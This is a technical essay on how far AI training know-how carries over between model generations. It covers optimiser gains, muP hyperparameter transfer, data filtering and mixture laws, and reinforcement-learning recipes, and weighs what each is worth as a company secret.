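When a technique's gain changes with scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who releases a series of Transformers with expert layers, all with the same design, each using more compute than the last. They compare the series with two older designs.

Measured against LSTMs trained to the same loss, the developer's efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year. The advantage grows because the Transformer pulls further ahead of the LSTM as budgets rise. Measured against dense Transformers, which have no expert layers, the advantage is 2× in the first year and 2× in every later year, so progress is zero. Nobody in this example has discovered anything since the first model. (The zero depends on the assumption of a constant twofold gain. If the gain from expert layers grows with compute, some progress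 would appear against dense Transformers as well.)

The sensible baseline for valuing a company's secret is whatever its rivals would use without it. No serious competitor would go back to LSTMs, so the Transformer's growing lead over them doesn't make anyone's private know-how more valuable. A secret improvement to the Transformer might save the same 20% of compute on every model for years, even while a chart of efficiency gains since 2012 shows a steep rise.

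### Optimiser gains that may fade

Research on optimisers has found the opposite pattern, in which a gain shrinks as models grow. Many papers had reported that a new optimiser trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW had often looked slow because researchers had tuned it badly. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe based on GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which could by itself account for many of the claimed gains.

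They then compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on four model sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They measured speed by how many tokens an optimiser needed to reach a given loss.

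The fastest optimisers all treat a matrix of weights as one object, as Muon does. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, and typically 1.3 times as fast on models below about 500 million. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast. Muon was best with smaller amounts of training text, but two related methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it when models were trained on at least eight times the recommended amount.

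*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a similar decline for a different group of optimisers. Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of each gradient, could beat AdamW on small models when each update processed a large batch of text, but they lost this advantage on larger models. Two other methods, MARS and AdEMAMix, stayed well ahead of AdamW. Wen and colleagues found Muon better than MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to batch size, so a company choosing an optimiser from either study would need to know which conditions resembled its own.

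If Muon's advantage kept falling at the rate Wen and colleagues measured, it would disappear in models with a few billion parameters. Yet Moonshot and DeepSeek both chose Muon for models with a trillion parameters or more. The decline may level off, or something other than model size may have caused part of it, though the two companies' choice does not prove that Muon saved compute at that size.

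One possible explanation is the settings used for the largest model. Wen and colleagues lacked the compute to tune every optimiser fully at 1.2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated from smaller models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that with a different way of scaling the settings, Muon, Soap and a third optimiser called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up was consistent only with two scaling rules together, one that reduces weight decay as models grow and another called muP.

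The result doesn't settle the matter, because the experiments used smaller batches than those of Wen and colleagues, and neither study went much beyond a billion parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites evidence on both sides, including studies where wrongly scaled settings make the gains disappear and others where the saving in data slows as models grow. Someone who obtained Muon's code without good rules for scaling its settings might therefore see its benefit shrink in larger models, while a more experienced team kept it.

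### Rules for moving settings to larger models

Developers search for the best learning rate on small models because they cannot train their largest model many times. But the best rate usually changes with model size. The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules for keeping the best rate stable as a network gets wider.

Each unit in a layer of width d adds up d weighted inputs. An optimiser such as Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. One update can therefore change the sum by an amount proportional to η × d. If a developer makes the network eight times wider and keeps η the same, each update can change the sum about eight times as much, and training may become unstable.

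muP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers proportional to 1/d and scales their starting weights to match. A rate of 0.008 that works at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 2,048. Each update then has about the same relative effect at both widths, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, so the best setting for the small network also suits the large one.

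In 2021, Yang and colleagues demonstrated the method by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as one full pretraining run, according to *σTransfer* (2026). *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes another test, in which they moved settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one with 350 million.

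The original rules covered only width. They did not guarantee that settings would carry over to a different architecture, batch size or length of training. These gaps matter because a new flagship model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these respects at once. Researchers have since filled some of them:

- *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) provides rules for all the changes in its title. It confirms that the best settings for a short run do not suit a longer one without adjustment.
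- *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests a version for mixture-of-experts models. The learning rate carried over between widths of 128, 256 and 512, but longer runs still favoured lower rates.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes recent findings that muP helps mainly in the early stages of training, and that developers must adjust weight decay to make the benefit last.

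A learning rate tuned for one model soon goes out of date, as the model's weights do. A rule that predicts the learning rate for any width can help with every later model, and it becomes more useful as full-size experiments get more expensive. muP, one such rule, has already needed fixes for deeper networks, expert layers and longer training runs, but later researchers extended it rather than starting again.

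Such rules barely show up in a list of compute-equivalent gains, because a developer with enough money could find the same settings by trial and error and end up with a model just as good. The rules save the cost of that search and reduce the risk of wasting a very large run on bad settings.

### Two ways to measure a year's gain

When a company says its methods have become several times more efficient in a year, the number depends on the compute budget at which it compared them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through an invented example. The essay is about whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more computing power, but the same arithmetic applies to the value of a secret.

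Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOPs, and its best model of 2026 with better algorithms and 3×10²⁵ FLOPs. To measure the gain from the better algorithms, it can estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs, the gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3×10²⁵), or about 3.3.

Alternatively, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOPs to match that smaller model. The gain is then only 2.5×.

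Both calculations are correct, but the first includes the extra benefit that the new algorithms get from a larger budget. Davidson guesses that companies use the first method and argues that it exaggerates only slightly, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months and compute does not grow much in between.

The exaggeration can be much larger over longer periods. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, expert layers give a gain of 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4× at 10²⁵. Someone who measured the technique only on the later model would credit its inventors with a fourfold gain, although most of that gain came from the growth in compute.

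A secret's value depends on the compute budget of whoever uses it. In the yearly example, the company saves a factor of 3.3 on its own new model, but a rival that stole the 2026 algorithms and had only 10²⁵ FLOPs would save a factor of 2.5. If the rival later bought more chips, the stolen algorithms would become more valuable to it, as long as nothing better had replaced them. A company that published only the 3.3 figure would overstate what its methods were worth to smaller competitors.

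### Anthropic's account of recent progress

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

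Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that the disclosure would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage somewhat, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Someone replied in the thread that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more compute.

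Much of the apparent conflict between this and the MIT study, in which most of the gain from better algorithms depended on growing budgets, comes from their different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress from the LSTMs of 2012, while Kaplan was writing about recent years, when leading developers already had the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule. Those two changes, which make up 88% of the MIT total, can therefore explain little of the difference between one recent Claude model and the next.

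The two accounts also measure different outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that show how much capability gain this measure misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

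Gains described as "algorithmic" may include improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public datasets and public recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 3.7-fold gain fits the MIT finding that changes to the Transformer since 2017 have brought modest gains. The MIT group did not test improvements in data.

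Reinforcement learning may also explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster when they did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. If so, a single advance in post-training could account for much of what Anthropic experienced as algorithmic progress.

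Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. Epoch considers better data a likelier explanation than scale-dependent techniques. Anthropic's disclosure fits that view, but it does not show how the company's compute budgets changed from year to year. A budget just below 10²⁶ FLOPs is also thousands of times larger than the one the MIT group extrapolated to, so Anthropic could be using many techniques that work only at large scale.

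Reinforcement learning could be one technique that grows more valuable with scale. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward the success, and Forethought suspects that the method works poorly or not at all below a certain model size, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its gains by technique, so outsiders cannot tell whether those gains came from a few methods that grew more valuable with scale or from many that had to be replaced.

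## Do data-mixture and data-filtering methods carry over?

Before pretraining a model, a developer has to decide which web pages to keep, how much of the text should be code, mathematics or scientific papers, and how often to repeat the best material. This work produces three things that a company might keep secret:

- a procedure, such as a way of scoring web pages or of comparing mixtures in small experiments
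- the settings that the procedure gives for a particular run, such as keeping the best 10% of pages or making a fifth of the text code
- the finished dataset

The settings usually go out of date first because they depend on model size, run length and the supply of text, which all tend to change between generations. A good procedure can produce new settings for each run, although researchers keep improving the procedures too. A dataset stays useful until developers need more or better text than it holds.

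### What better data has been worth

Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from newer data between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5× a year, and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes, or about 1.2× a year.

Patel and Han combined recipes ranging from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's with each year's collection of text, and trained small models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. The gains from data and from recipes were largely independent.

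The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, is far larger. Its makers started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a filter to predict which pages would improve a model.

Newer collections did not always do better. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, scored well below OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is partly because OLMES mostly tests skills that ordinary English web pages teach. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, because it has much more text. So the ranking of two datasets can depend on the benchmark and the length of the run.

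Patel and Han give several reasons to expect smaller gains from data in large models. Low-quality text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model may be able to absorb both. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times. And the best text runs out sooner now that developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends, which they do because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

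A budget of 10²⁶ FLOPs is ten million times larger than the largest budget in the experiment, so the 12-fold figure is a poor guide to what a filter is worth to a leading company today.

### Why a filter setting goes out of date

Suppose a company has collected one trillion tokens of web text, ranked the pages by quality and kept the best 10%, which leaves 100 billion tokens. If it trains a model on 200 billion tokens, it goes through this text twice, and if it trains the next model on two trillion tokens with the same filter, it goes through the text 20 times.

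In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure the effect of such repetition. Up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text. With four passes, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had a final loss only 0.5% higher than it would have had with new text throughout. Further passes kept helping until about the sixteenth, after which the benefit faded quickly.

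They summarised the results in a formula. If a model reads U different tokens once and then repeats them R times, its training is worth about as much as

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. However often the model repeats the text, D′ can never exceed 16U. The formula gives these values for the company's two runs:

| Share of text kept | Passes in the 200-billion-token run | Worth in fresh tokens | Passes in the two-trillion-token run | Worth in fresh tokens |
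|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 197 billion | 20 | 1.18 trillion |
| 30% | 0.7 | 200 billion | 6.7 | 1.72 trillion |
| 100% | 0.2 | 200 billion | 2 | 1.97 trillion |

The strict filter wastes almost none of the short training run but about 40% of the long one. The company might still be right to use it in the long run if the best pages are good enough to make up for that loss. The formula can't show whether they are, because it treats all text as equally good. Choosing the filter's threshold is therefore harder for the next model than it was for the first.

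In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues observed this reversal in models that learn to match images with captions. They compared training on all 128 million image-caption pairs in a dataset with training on the roughly 10% kept by a popular filter. When the models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million samples, when models trained on the filtered data had seen each pair roughly 35 times, unfiltered data gave better results. With another filter, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best in the shortest runs and keeping 40% worked best in the longest.

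Goyal and colleagues concluded that developers should choose a filter for a particular compute budget, and proposed a method for doing so. They divide the data into pools by quality, then measure how useful each pool is at first and how quickly its usefulness falls with repetition. From these measurements they predict how well any combination of pools will work at a given budget. A company that knew this method could recalculate its threshold for each new run, which it could not do if it knew only the rule "keep 10%".

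### Could large models do without filters?

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model for ten passes over the best tenth of a large web dataset worked better than one pass over the whole dataset, at several compute budgets. This held only when they increased weight decay, which limits how closely the model can fit text it has seen many times. On a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the average benchmark score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. They suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes.

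A filter setting can therefore stay useful longer if the rest of the training recipe changes with it. Someone who stole the filtered dataset but trained on it with ordinary settings might wrongly conclude that the filter was too strict. Fang and colleagues add that if text were much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the larger dataset would probably beat many passes over its best tenth.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested that situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models on each sample until more passes stopped helping. On a sample of 670 million tokens, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best results with enough compute and at least 330 million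 parameters.

Large models also coped well with text that seems worthless. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "capital" in a sentence about Paris. The researchers expect false statements that look like good text to do more harm, but a brief check of Common Crawl found few pages that contradicted the answers to a set of exam questions.

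Their result does not make filters obsolete yet. The more text there is, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text works better than filtered text. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would start to work better at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5×10²⁶, some 2,000 times less. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

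The best threshold might loosen, as it did for Goyal and colleagues' image models, long before a company should drop its filter. The evidence for this in language models is weaker. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend, after allowing for noise, in tests of different thresholds with several model sizes and training lengths.

### How small runs predict a mixture

A filter decides which pages to keep, while a mixture decides how much each kind of text contributes. Trying every mixture at full size would cost far too much, so developers usually start with small "proxy" models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the approach that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. It has three steps:

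1. Train many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and test them all on the same tasks.
2. For each task i, fit a formula that predicts the score from the mixture. Ai2 uses c_i + exp(A_i·p), where p lists the share of each kind of text, and c_i and A_i are numbers fitted to the results.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any kind of text more than a set number of times.

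Ai2's proxies have 30 million parameters. For m kinds of text, Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs, or 75 runs for 24 kinds. When they trained both proxies and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, the two rankings of the mixtures had a correlation of about 0.9. With proxies of only one million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73.

This approach depends on what the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls an implicit assumption, that the best mixtures for a proxy are also among the best for the full-size model. Formulas that include model size make it possible to check this. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed two. In the simpler one, the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

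L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where h_i is the share of text from source i and the other letters are constants fitted to small runs. The shares appear in only one term, which contains neither N nor D, so the formula gives the same best mixture for every model. In the more complex version, A and B also depend on the shares, and the best mixture changes with scale.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The simpler formula predicted the loss to within about 2% on every kind of text except Wikipedia, where it was off by 4.5%. They then used it to choose a mixture for a new model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 58 on a group of benchmarks, compared with 52 for a model trained on the dataset's original proportions.

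This is good evidence that a mixture can carry over to a model five times larger. But the small runs together used about four times as much compute as one run of the 7-billion-parameter model. The method saves money only if the final run is much larger than that, or if the company can use the fitted formula for more than one model.

### Where the predictions fail

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, tested a bigger jump in model size. They studied mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on carefully chosen text, in mixture-of-experts models. They fitted their own formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and used it to choose a data mixture for one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active).

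The best mixture changed with model size. Larger models benefited from more general-knowledge text and less mathematics and code, apparently because extra parameters help more with some subjects than others. When Li and colleagues compared three model sizes, going from the smallest to the largest reduced the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much as going from the smallest to the middle one. For mathematics, the ratio was 2.4.

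On the 55-billion-parameter model, a hand-designed mixture gave an average score of 0.496. Copying the best mixture for small models gave 0.514, Shukor and colleagues' method gave 0.526, and the new formula, which allows for model size, gave 0.532. Copying the outdated small-model mixture therefore achieved half of the new formula's improvement over the hand-designed mixture.

*MergeMix* (2026) reports a similar result over a smaller jump in model size. The best mid-training mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a hand-tuned mixture on a 16-billion-parameter model.

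Repetition can cause much larger errors. Shukor and colleagues assumed that no text would run out, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when it does, using a small, high-quality collection of Wikipedia articles mixed with a large amount of ordinary web text. If a share h of a run's T tokens comes from a collection of n tokens, the run reads that collection T·h/n times. A test run one-sixteenth as long, with the same mixture, reads it one-sixteenth as many times. The test therefore makes a mixture with a large share of Wikipedia text look much better than it would be in the full run.

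Zhou and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the collection by the same factor as the run, which keeps the number of passes the same. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a single short test's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 0.85 without this correction, almost the largest error possible, and by 0.10 with it.

The correction does not always help. It made the prediction worse for the smallest model tested, which had 30 million parameters. Tests at four run lengths without the correction were more accurate, but they used 94% as many tokens as the final run. The correction saves tokens by letting researchers rely on one small test.

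The best number of passes over each kind of text might carry over better than its percentage share, but recent studies disagree about what that number depends on. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that it rises with the length of the run and falls as the collection gets larger, and that smaller models tolerate more repetition. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it depends mainly on the kind of text, slightly on model size and hardly at all on the amount of unique high-quality text. If the second result holds up, a company could measure the best number for each kind of text and use it for several generations with only small adjustments.

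Other parts of the training recipe can also change which dataset looks best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset with a version that had fewer duplicates. The original did better at one learning rate, but the other version did better at a slightly higher one. Companies normally tune a full-size model's learning rate to suit its data, so testing datasets at a single, arbitrary rate can lead them to choose the wrong one.

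Wang and colleagues found that training the proxies at a far lower learning rate than usual mostly solves the problem, even though it trains the proxies themselves badly. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the ranking from proxies with 125 million parameters then correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with one billion. A company could apply this small piece of know-how to every later choice of data, and it would leave no trace in the finished model's settings.

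Procedures get replaced too. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a formula that chose better mixtures than several earlier formulas, including the simpler of Shukor and colleagues' two. Li and colleagues had improved on both of Shukor's formulas a few months earlier. But the basic method of fitting a formula to small runs and solving for the best mixture has stayed the same. For Olmo 3, Ai2 adapted an earlier team's formula.

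### Reusing a mixture when the data changes

Most studies of mixtures assume that the available datasets stay the same. Chen and colleagues report that during the development of the three OLMo generations, Ai2 repeatedly added, removed and revised datasets and split them into finer categories. Each change could alter the best mixture, and repeating all the proxy runs every time would take a lot of compute.

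Their solution is to keep the old proportions among the unchanged datasets and treat them as one. Suppose a mixture has three datasets with shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the company adds a fourth. It then only has to choose how to split the mixture between the old group and the new dataset. If the best split is 40% old and 60% new, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

Chen and colleagues tested this over five changes to the data, which increased the number of categories from 24 to 64. They measured the improvement over using each category in proportion to its size.

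| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep all the unaffected proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most of them | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keep the old proxy runs instead of the proportions | 268 | 11.4% |

Keeping all the unaffected proportions gave 95% of the improvement with 74% fewer proxy runs. It also worked better than starting again with a similar number of runs. When Chen and colleagues did that after every change, the improvement was only 10.8%.

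Reusing old proportions works less well when new data teaches the same skills as old data. For example, after Ai2 added a large collection of code, Chen and colleagues got their best results by also recalculating the share of web pages about software and leaving the other web topics alone. A company that knows which datasets overlap can therefore save more work than one that kept only the percentages.

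The best mixture also depends on the length of the final run, which determines how soon each dataset runs out. When Chen and colleagues allowed more repetition, their method gave more weight to the most useful topics, such as software development, and less to literature. In a longer run with the same limit on repetition, the most useful topics reach the limit sooner, so the mixture has to give them less weight and give more to others, such as literature. The tests of reuse all used models with one billion parameters, so they are better evidence that old proportions still work when the data changes than that they still work after a large change in scale.

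### Finished datasets and synthetic text

A finished dataset can become too small. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens. A run that long would go through OpenWebText 5,000 times. It would go through DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset of about 3.8 trillion tokens that many of these researchers used, about 12 times.

The unfiltered archive behind a dataset stays useful longer than the dataset, because a company can filter it again with a looser threshold or a better method. Old archives may even gain value. Mohri and colleagues expect Common Crawl to contain more and more AI-generated text, and their own collection, which ends before 2023, probably has little. They do not know whether the newer text will harm models. If it does, a company that saved an older crawl would have data that rivals could no longer collect from the live web.

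Developers also use models to write new training text or to rephrase existing pages, for example by turning a rambling page into a clear explanation. The quality of this synthetic data depends on the model that writes it. When a better model arrives, a company can reuse its procedure (its choice of source pages, instructions to the model and checks on the results) to get better text. It may then be worth replacing the text it made a year earlier, even if the procedure has hardly changed.

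A thief who stole only the procedure and had a weaker model would therefore get weaker text, at least until that model improved. Stealing the finished text would let the thief train on it without ever having access to the model that wrote it, but the thief would have to steal again to keep up.

No experiment has yet shown how quickly synthetic text loses its value in this way. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, and they list as an open question whether using a model to expand a small, high-quality collection works better than training on the original collection several times.

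Synthetic text could also change the best filter setting. Mohri and colleagues suggest that if low-quality pages help because they contain useful information, good synthetic text would add to the supply of high-quality text and so delay the point at which unfiltered data becomes the better choice. If low-quality pages help mainly by stopping a model from memorising its data, synthetic text might be the better choice at any budget. In either case, a company might have to reconsider its filter because its best model had improved, even if the web pages and the length of the run were unchanged.

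## Do reinforcement-learning recipes and infrastructure carry over?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have been spending more and more on this stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model of January 2025, with about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). For V3.2, released that December, post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

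The know-how behind this stage has four layers:

- the update rule, a formula that turns scores into changes to the weights
- the scaling recipe, the settings and safeguards that keep a long run improving
- the infrastructure, the software that generates answers, grades them and updates the model
- the tasks and their graders

A developer can change any of these without a new pretraining run. So if a technique is kept from one reasoning model to the next, the developer could usually have dropped it, even when the models share a base model.

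### The update rule

Most current update rules are based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general method from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score an answer will get. The actual score minus the predicted one is the answer's advantage, A. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

To save time, developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Each token contributes

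min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

to the quantity that training maximises, where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. This stops one batch from moving the model too far.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, removes the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but DeepSeek's published formula for V3.2 does not. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, DeepSeek used GRPO for V3 because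 dropping the critic saves memory and speeds up training.

Researchers soon changed the ratio and the clipping:

- DAPO (2025) raises the upper limit. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts with a 1% probability gains nothing from rising above 1.2%, so unusual choices spread slowly and the model's answers can lose their variety. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives DAPO's limits as 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards.
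- GSPO (2025) computes one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length. GRPO corrects each token separately although the grader scores the answer as a whole, and this mismatch can make training unstable.
- CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing. Under PPO's rule, a token that passes the limit drops out of the update completely.

Other parts of the formula are still open to revision. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so decisive and irrelevant steps get equal credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to fix this, including one that generates extra continuations from points partway through an answer to see which steps helped. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (November 2026) asked whether developers could drop the importance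 ratio. Computing it takes extra memory, and many runs make only about four updates per batch.

GRPO has lasted well so far. DeepSeek used it for V3, R1, V3.2 and V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the settings for V4 stayed close to those of the company's earlier work. GRPO's successors also still judge an answer against others to the same question. A company that learned this idea in 2024 could still use it two years later, but it would probably have needed to update GRPO's clipping rule by then.

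### How far a long run can go

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, studied which choices still help when a run gets much longer. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which 1,000 were held back for testing. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each test problem.

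They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A, which earlier meant advantage, is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a run has made about 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid, so further compute soon adds little unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

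Khatri and colleagues first tested training choices one at a time on a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and varied the model size, answer length and batch size.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's rule | Much higher ceiling |
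| Leaving out groups in which all answers get the same score | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the answer generators immediately | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
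| Different ways of rescaling advantages | Little difference |

Longer answers and larger batches would both have looked worse in a short test, so a developer who chose settings from short runs alone could have picked the worse option for long ones, as with the 2020 scaling rule.

The importance of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all versions reached the same ceiling within the 0.02 margin of error. Going back to DAPO's rule, for instance, only slowed learning somewhat. The components apparently protect against overlapping problems, so the others make up for a missing one. However, while higher precision made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, it helped on the larger mixture-of-experts model. Someone who copied ScaleRL and cut the parts that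 seemed redundant might therefore need them for the next generation.

Several choices mattered because they kept training stable. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more than a tenth of its answers reached the length limit. It lasted about 6,000 GPU-hours with higher precision and about 7,000 with CISPO. ScaleRL ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without becoming unstable. It contains no new technique, so its value lies in knowing which published techniques work together over a long run.

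### How well early results predict later ones

For the 100,000-GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half and predicted the second. The prediction was close, with a ceiling of 0.645 compared with 0.655 from a fit to the whole run. The choice of curve mattered a great deal, because a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same half that the model would eventually solve every problem. On the mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

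These tests predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, using the same model and problems. They don't show that a small model's curve predicts a large model's. A developer with a new base model can reuse the method but has to fit the curve again.

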